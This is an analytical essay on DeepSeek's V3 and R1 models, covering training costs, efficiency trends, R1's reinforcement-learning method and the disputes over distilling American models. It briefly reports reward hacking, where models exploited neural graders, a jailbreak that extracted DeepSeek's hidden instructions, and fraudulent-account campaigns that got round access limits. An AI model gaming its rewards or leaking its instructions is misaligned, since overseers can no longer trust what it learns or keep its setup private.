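DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the theoretical speed and halves the memory for the numbers stored that way, but it risks rounding errors. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the program to scale its neighbours down nearly to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision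 when it adds up long sums, which produced errors of up to 2% in one test. Its code therefore moves each running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that in trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. DeepSeek was the first to publish such a result for a model of this size, though leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

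DeepSeek trained V3 with multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts not only the next token but also what comes after it, so it learns more from each passage. DeepSeek can remove the modules that make the extra predictions after training or use them to generate text faster. The technique improved scores in DeepSeek's tests, but Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that it also lengthens training and that the tests did not count the extra time. It is therefore unclear how much compute the technique saved overall.

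The hardest problem was traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so most tokens had to travel to their experts and back. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's unrestricted H100, but its links to other chips in the same machine are slower, at about 100 gigabytes a second compared with 225 by Epoch AI's figures, and the links between machines are slower still. Epoch AI estimated that if all the traffic had gone over the links between machines, sending tokens to their experts would have taken 11 days of the run. With the return trips and the second pass that adjusts the parameters, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days that pretraining lasted.

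DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote low-level code for moving the data. It also devised a schedule, DualPipe, in which a chip works on one batch while it sends and receives data for another. Communication and computation would have taken about equal time, so doing nearly all of the communication during computation saved up to half the training time.

### From chip-hours to dollars

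DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1's training cost became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
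| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Making training data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

Many people doubted the V3 figure, but anyone can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3 that gives

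6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 2.664 million chip-hours could in theory have delivered 1.4 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek would have needed 23% of that. Epoch AI calls this utilization rate unspectacular and sees no evidence of underreporting. It finds it more puzzling that the run was so expensive, which it attributes mainly to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

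In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 does not evade the known scaling laws. The estimate is close to DeepSeek's reported figure partly by luck, because Press assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, a length that DeepSeek introduced only in the short extension stage. Press also assumed a much lower price per chip-hour, which brought the estimated cost down to $2.9 million.

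Outsiders can count V3's parameters because the model is public, but these checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the true cost would still have been only about $11 million.

The $294,000 figure for R1 led to a new round of misleading headlines. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, says in its subheading that R1 was made for $300,000, though the article explains that the base model cost roughly $6 million more. Epoch AI had estimated R1's extra training at about $1 million in January, which was too high. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would have revealed more chips than was consistent with its public account. DeepSeek eventually reported using 512 chips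 for less than two weeks, which doesn't support that suspicion, though the figure is DeepSeek's own.

### The comparison with Llama

V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published that model's training time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. V3 took one eleventh as many chip-hours and is about as good as Llama or somewhat better.

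Nearly all of the roughly 11-fold difference comes from activating fewer parameters. Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token (2,448 billion against 250 billion). If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the remaining factor of about 1.13 means that DeepSeek's chips did about 13% more useful arithmetic per hour than Meta's. Eight-bit training could in theory have doubled the rate, so the traffic between experts probably used up most of that gain. The engineering on the H800 was still necessary to make a mixture of experts practical.

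This explains V3's cost but not its quality. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have cost as little to train but been much worse. Sanderson and colleagues collect comparisons of mixture-of-experts models with dense models of equal quality. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, trained about seven times as fast as its dense counterpart, and a small DeepSeek model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving. If V3's gain is in that range, better data and the other design changes must explain the rest of the elevenfold saving.

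Comparing V3 with Llama also makes V3 look better, because Meta was well funded but used an older design. Epoch AI notes that the smaller Llama 3 70B used about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks because it lacked many of V3's improvements. A Chinese lab would have to pass OpenAI and Anthropic, which were ahead of Meta and did not publish their training compute.

### What the figure leaves out

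DeepSeek's report gives the $5.576 million figure and says in the same paragraph that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it contributed.) Those experiments take a great deal of computing. Patel and colleagues write that developing latent attention alone occupied a team for several months. The figure would also exclude failed and abandoned training runs, although DeepSeek says that the final run never had to go back to an earlier state.

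The $5.6 million also leaves out staff pay. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees and mention reports of salaries above $1.3 million for the most promising candidates. Even at an assumed average of $200,000, the payroll would be $30 million a year, more than five times the cost of the final run.

The $5.6 million covers only part of the hardware cost. It is based on a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which includes some of the cost of buying the chip, but only for the two months of the run. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it also has to pay for the chips the rest of the time.

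A less obvious omission is the cost of making the R1 series model that DeepSeek used to produce examples of reasoning for V3's post-training. The $5.576 million can hardly include that cost, because V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, while R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged a bigger omission. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, and claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate its cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Distillation would not change the reported number of chip-hours, which is supported by the count of operations. But if the accusations are true, American companies paid for part of what V3 learned.

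### How many chips DeepSeek had

The most cited estimate of DeepSeek's total resources comes from Patel and colleagues, who believe that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s like those that trained V3, and another 10,000 were H100s. The rest would be H20s, a later export model that is much less useful for training. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million.

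These numbers are less certain than they look. Patel and colleagues state the chip counts as beliefs and refer readers to a commercial model for the details. They say only that they are "confident" hardware spending exceeded $500 million, a third of their own estimate. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives a different server figure, $1.3 billion, which it took from the SemiAnalysis report. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which used them for trading.

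There is little independent confirmation of the 50,000 figure. Amodei repeated it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but added that nobody could be certain of it and corrected his earlier statements that all of the chips were H100s. Reuters, in a story CTV News carried as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, reported that US officials believed DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has acknowledged using 2,048 H800s to train V3 and some older A100s for preparatory experiments on R1. A cautious reading is that it had well over 2,048 chips, probably tens of thousands, and that the number it could devote to training is unknown.

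If the estimate of 50,000 chips is roughly right, DeepSeek had 438 million chip-hours available a year, and V3's final training run used 0.6% of them. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

A fair comparison is therefore between two final training runs or between two companies' whole budgets. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 cost somewhere between a ninth and a quarter as much. The popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions compares the cost of a single run with the spending of whole companies.

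### Was V3 simply on trend?

Amodei argued that even this smaller saving was ordinary. Every AI company keeps finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which he treated as a twofold difference in compute, so a model at V3's level should have been about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet. He therefore called V3 "on-trend at best".

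The argument is valid, but its inputs are uncertain. Amodei, who heads a competing company, guessed both the fourfold yearly rate and the twofold discount, and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. The factor of eight also assumes a full year of progress, but by his own dates V3 came seven to ten months after the American models it approached. Over that period, the fourfold rate and the discount together would make it 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper.

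A better-documented rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results on two standard tests of word prediction from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months. Applying different rates to V3, with Amodei's dates and his twofold discount, gives these expectations:

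| Assumed trend | Fall in compute or cost per year | Expected saving for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (slow end for Ho and colleagues) | 1.8-fold | 2.8 to 3.3 times |
| Halving every 8 months (their central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 3.7 to 4.8 times |
| Halving every 6 months (Amodei's guess) | 4-fold | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| Halving every 5 months (fast end for Ho and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 5.3 to 8 times |

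If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost 3.6 to nine times less to train than Sonnet. That is compatible with the trend. But the ranges are so wide that V3 could also have cost about half what the central estimate predicts, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell without knowing Sonnet's cost.

Amodei's rate is higher than Ho and colleagues' partly because it includes better hardware. Chips used for machine learning double in performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year, and 2.8 × 1.4 is almost four. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two older examples that also combine hardware and software, and their rates are similar. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in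 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. However, DeepSeek had presumably bought its H800s before the US banned their sale in October 2023, so it gained little from newer hardware. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is therefore the fairer comparison, and by that standard DeepSeek did well.

A smooth yearly rate may also be the wrong model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change: the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that all current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Long periods of small refinements separated these changes. If progress works that way, a long-run average is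 a poor guide to any particular ten months, and a run of several useful improvements like V3's could be well above the typical rate for 2024.

Even if Amodei is right that V3 was only on trend, being on trend means that a Chinese company was keeping up with American ones in compute efficiency. He called it geopolitically significant that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's software was about six months behind that of the leading American labs in efficiency, similar to the overall lag. V3 showed that inefficiency would not hold Chinese labs back for long, though it did not revolutionize the economics of AI.

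### What efficiency does to a lead

Investors in January 2025 took cheaper training to mean that chips, and therefore America's advantage in them, mattered less. Pilz and colleagues had explained more than a year earlier why this does not follow. They describe two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of capability costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer can achieve more with the budget it already has. If everyone gets the improvement, the developer with the most compute still reaches new capabilities first, while the others reach its old ones sooner.

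A simple calculation turns this into a lag. Suppose that capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, that efficiency grows by a factor g every year, and that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. With an unchanged amount of compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = R, or

t = ln R / ln g.

If efficiency grows fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of 20 months. If it grows only 2.8-fold, the lead is 27 months. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the lead in time even if the compute ratio stays the same. If American companies had two to three times as much compute as DeepSeek, as Amodei guessed, the lead at fourfold growth would be six to nine and a half months. This is close to the measured lags, although the calculation assumes that both sides use their compute equally well.

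By the same formula, if a moratorium froze American capability while efficiency kept improving elsewhere, the access effect alone would let a follower catch up within that time, without any extra chips. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on where the efficiency gains come from. If most of them come from American labs and reach China through papers and products, g would fall during an American pause and the lag would grow.

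Several things can favour either leaders or followers. When performance on a task has a ceiling, followers catch up after the leader reaches it, as happened long ago with programs that read handwritten digits. Leaders can pull further ahead by increasing their spending faster than anyone else, or by keeping their discoveries secret. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues expected secrecy to favour the biggest developers, because OpenAI had published the details of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4. DeepSeek, however, published its methods. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any improvement almost immediately, and Amodei expected American companies to put the savings into better models at the same huge cost.

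American labs may gain more from V3's main idea than DeepSeek did. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute, and put the mixture of experts in the second group. In tests on tiny language models, the improvements they tested from the first group were together worth up to three and a half times as much compute, while those from the second made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. With models this small, the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect is at the frontier, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers similar evidence. It estimates that at very small scales, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only about a 20-fold increase in compute, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field.

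### Whether Chinese labs are still more efficient

The evidence from 2026 is thin, and most of it concerns the cost of using models rather than training them. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the calculations in attention about tenfold. He thought they did this because they were short of chips, while American labs at first just used more compute. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, said that recent models from Z.ai and Moonshot handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks.

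A low price is weak evidence of an efficient model. When R1 came out, it cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60. Epoch AI thought that most of this 27-fold difference came from OpenAI's profit margins, since DeepSeek was selling at close to cost. The same may be true of the fivefold difference in 2026. Kanitkar's figure also compares models of different quality, and a model that does only the easier three quarters of the work should be cheaper. Showing that Chinese labs train more efficiently would require comparing the training compute of two equally good models from the same year, one Chinese and one American.

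The size of the lag offers an indirect check. According to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites, the United States has 74% of the world's compute. China therefore has at most 26%, which gives the United States at least a 2.8-fold advantage. With efficiency growing fourfold a year, that advantage corresponds to a lag of at least nine months, but the broad measurements for 2026 gave four to eight months. National totals are a poor guide to how much compute laboratories use for training, because much of it serves customers or has nothing to do with language models, and a difference of a few months could easily be noise. If the difference is real, either greater Chinese efficiency or distillation would explain it.

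## How R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and how much it depended on American work

Premise 3 of the restraint argument is that China would keep up its pace if the US slowed. That is doubtful if Chinese labs advance mainly by following American ones. R1 is a good case to check, because DeepSeek described how it built the model and even listed approaches that had failed. A follower can gain from a leader through at least four channels:

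- knowing that a thing is possible, because someone has done it;
- published research;
- open weights and free software tools;
- distillation of the leader's models.

An American slowdown would close some of these channels and leave others open, so it matters which ones DeepSeek used.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, gave many results but little detail about the method. It stated that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training needed little data. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. On the AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad, it would have placed among the top 500 students in the country. On a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter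 Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, three of the researchers discussed how o1 backtracks while working through a problem and how strongly its results improve when it uses more compute to think.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the chains of thought, so customers paid for tokens they could not read, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage. It also wanted to be able to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies.

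OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which made the model harder to distil. Competitors could collect its final answers but not the pages of working behind them, and a student model most needs to imitate the working. In September 2024, rival labs therefore knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and roughly how well, but they had to find out for themselves how to do it.

### R1-Zero: learning from right and wrong answers

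DeepSeek started with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning to V3's pretrained base without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because models learn to exploit such graders, a problem known as reward hacking, and because retraining the grader takes compute.

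The learning algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once. If we ignore the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. The training objective limits how much one step can gain by changing these probabilities, and it penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek updated every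 400 steps.

If three of the four answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen what the base model can already do some of the time. DeepSeek ran into this limit in its first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which produced longer, repetitive answers and did no better on the AIME. Reinforcement learning began to work well when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion or more parameters.

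An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made training easier, but DeepSeek could probably have built a reasoning model without it.

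Over the full run of 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, 16 to each of 32 questions per step. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model increasingly went back over its own work.

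DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model discovered by itself, but two facts in its paper make the discovery look a little less spontaneous. First, the word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which it says caused a jump in both length and score. Second, V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, so the base model had seen people check their work. Still, nobody had given R1-Zero examples of good chains of thought.

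### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four stages, and its paper reports scores after each one. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | New training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
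|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The few thousand examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept answers that were correct and legible, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. Of the 800,000 examples, about 600,000 were reasoning by an intermediate model, filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 were general examples, some reused from V3's training.

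In the last stage of training, DeepSeek also used neural networks to grade helpfulness and safety, because no program can check whether a poem is good. It used the preference grader only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

The later stages made R1 usable but added only two points on the AIME. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the stage that used no worked examples, whether from OpenAI's models or any other source. In programming, however, the later stages added a lot.

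| Benchmark | Task | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
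| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's lead of 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME is a small fraction of one question. DeepSeek used the o1 scores OpenAI had reported, because o1 is hard to access from mainland China, and the two companies did not test under identical conditions. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. This is some evidence that R1 had not simply memorised old problems. DeepSeek's SWE-Bench figure is less certain. CAISI later measured only 25.4% for R1, and the difference is probably due in part to the different software CAISI used around the model.

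DeepSeek's statement that R1 was "on par" with o1 is therefore about right for mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. On questions about obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining, o1 was 17 points ahead.

### Proof that it was possible

DeepSeek previewed R1 only about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September, so it could hardly have started from nothing then. DeepSeek researchers had published GRPO that February, in work on mathematical reasoning, so the company was already doing reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1.

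OpenAI's o1 proved that this line of work would produce results if a lab spent enough on it. Such proof is valuable to a company with limited compute, which must choose among many ideas that might fail. The timing suggests that this proof mattered. Alibaba also released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, before the end of 2024, and two Chinese companies probably did not reach the same point within months of o1 by coincidence.

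One DeepSeek experiment bears on whether the company needed o1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, too early for its training data to include text by o1. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. So the method works on a model that wasn't trained on the output of a reasoning model. But 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the experiment can't show whether DeepSeek would have paid for the full-scale run without OpenAI's example. The paper also doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out or ran it later on an older model.

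### Published research and free software

R1's foundations are largely American. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, in 2022. GRPO simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. Meta researchers had described the multi-token prediction that DeepSeek used in V3. All of this work was public well before o1, so DeepSeek got it at the same time as everyone else.

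No published work explained how to build o1, and DeepSeek's failed experiments show that it had to search for a method. It tried rewarding the model for each correct step instead of only for the final answer, an approach on which Hunter Lightman, later one of the o1 researchers, had published. DeepSeek had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct, and the model could easily earn rewards without producing correct steps. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to guide the search. A lab that knew how OpenAI had built o1 would presumably have skipped any approaches that OpenAI had already ruled out.

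DeepSeek relied less on open weights. It pretrained V3 itself, and R1 is built on V3. For experiments with smaller models, it used its own older models and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its only use of Meta's Llama in the R1 work was to train it on R1's outputs. Free software was more important. DeepSeek generated R1's millions of practice answers with vLLM, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley, for running language models efficiently. Anyone with a copy of such a program can keep using and modifying it.

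### The distillation dispute

In late January 2025, soon after R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly distilling its models. Froman also describes how researchers at Wallarm, a security company, tricked DeepSeek's chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. They thought the result "seemed to indicate" that knowledge from OpenAI's models had been transferred to it. This is weak evidence, because the web by then contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on the web would have absorbed some of it.

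DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers by OpenAI models, but said they had not added such answers on purpose. They also said the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024. If so, its pretraining text could include answers by GPT-4 but not by o1.

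Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 had shown that the training method works without OpenAI's data. This is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's word, but it shows only that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1's reasoning. The denial also covers only reasoning examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check where all of the 200,000 general examples came from.

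DeepSeek's experiments show why a lab would be tempted to train on a stronger model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate 800,000 examples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. For a small model, then, distillation took less computing power and worked better. However, none of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored as high as R1 on that test. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

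The accusations of 2026 were more specific and concerned much larger operations. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. The same month, according to the online journal Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries.

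Together, the three companies made sixteen million exchanges, 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. Some of the exchanges may have been useless for training, but the volume was easily large enough to matter.

In April, a White House memo repeated the accusation, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this pure slander. A State Department cable said that distilled models seem comparable on certain benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system", according to a Reuters story on GMA Network. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns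 to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies allegedly spread their requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", as quoted by CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to "scientific and technological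 self-reliance".

The advisory directly contradicts DeepSeek's account of its early models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory alleges that distillation contributed to both V3 and R1. But most of the American models it lists as targets came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to R1. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of the campaigns to late 2024, when V3's pretraining text was already several months old. If these dates are right, distillation on this scale could have affected the last stages of V3's and R1's training, but not the pretraining, which took nearly all of the compute.

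It is still unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure the effect on Chinese AI as a whole. The figures cover accounts, exchanges and tokens, and nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without this material. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in making the charge, and DeepSeek has one in denying it. The analysts Osmonbekov interviewed thought that Chinese labs' more efficient methods were also an important part of the explanation.

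The evidence suggests that distillation contributed little to R1's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, R1-Zero achieved most of R1's performance in mathematics without worked examples, and other labs have reproduced the method. There is a much stronger case that distillation contributed substantially to the models of 2026. Several companies and the government have made detailed accusations about them. Those models also have to do long tasks with software tools, which are harder to check automatically than arithmetic, and Anthropic said that the three labs had targeted this kind of skill.

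### What flowed the other way

By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other model of its kind on the site. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another *Nature* referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had basically revealed its methods, so others could verify and improve its algorithms. Hugging Face, a US-based company, was among those that began open reproductions of R1.

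American models also gained directly from R1. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's outputs, and the resulting model scored 70.0% on the 2024 AIME. It beat OpenAI's o1-mini on all but one of the benchmarks DeepSeek tested, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

V3 also contributed new engineering. DeepSeek developed latent attention and the method of balancing experts without a penalty, and American companies were free to use both. It is unclear how much the leading companies used either, because they rarely publish their methods. They can't have learned the basic idea of a reasoning model from R1, since OpenAI had it first. The benefit of DeepSeek's work is easiest to see in universities and companies that work with open models, which OpenAI had told almost nothing about how o1 worked.

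This record fits only part of the slipstream claim that Toner, Xiao and Ding made in 2023. OpenAI did go first, and its success probably persuaded DeepSeek to commit its scarce compute. But Toner, Xiao and Ding had described Chinese labs as reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, and there was no published research on o1 to reproduce. DeepSeek worked out a method and then explained publicly how to train such a model, which OpenAI had not done. OpenAI's secrecy also did little to extend its lead, as R1's lag of three to four months was among the shortest on record. A workable training method turned out to be not very hard to find for a lab that already had a strong base model.

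However, R1 is a single case, and its circumstances favoured a follower. The method was simple, DeepSeek had already been working on most of its parts, and the extra training cost little. An advance that needs a much larger pretraining run, or years of trial and error, would be harder to match from a public demonstration alone.

### Which channels would close if the leader stopped

If American developers stopped training better models, they would stop providing new proof of what is possible. This would affect Chinese labs only after a delay, because they could still aim to match existing American models. Estimates in mid-2026 put the time they needed to match the best of these, Mythos Preview, at nine to eleven months. For most of that time, a halt would have little effect on which research directions they chose. Afterward, they would have to try ideas that nobody had shown to work, and more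 of their compute would go into failures like DeepSeek's tree search. They would run out of American examples to follow sooner if American companies had kept some advances secret.

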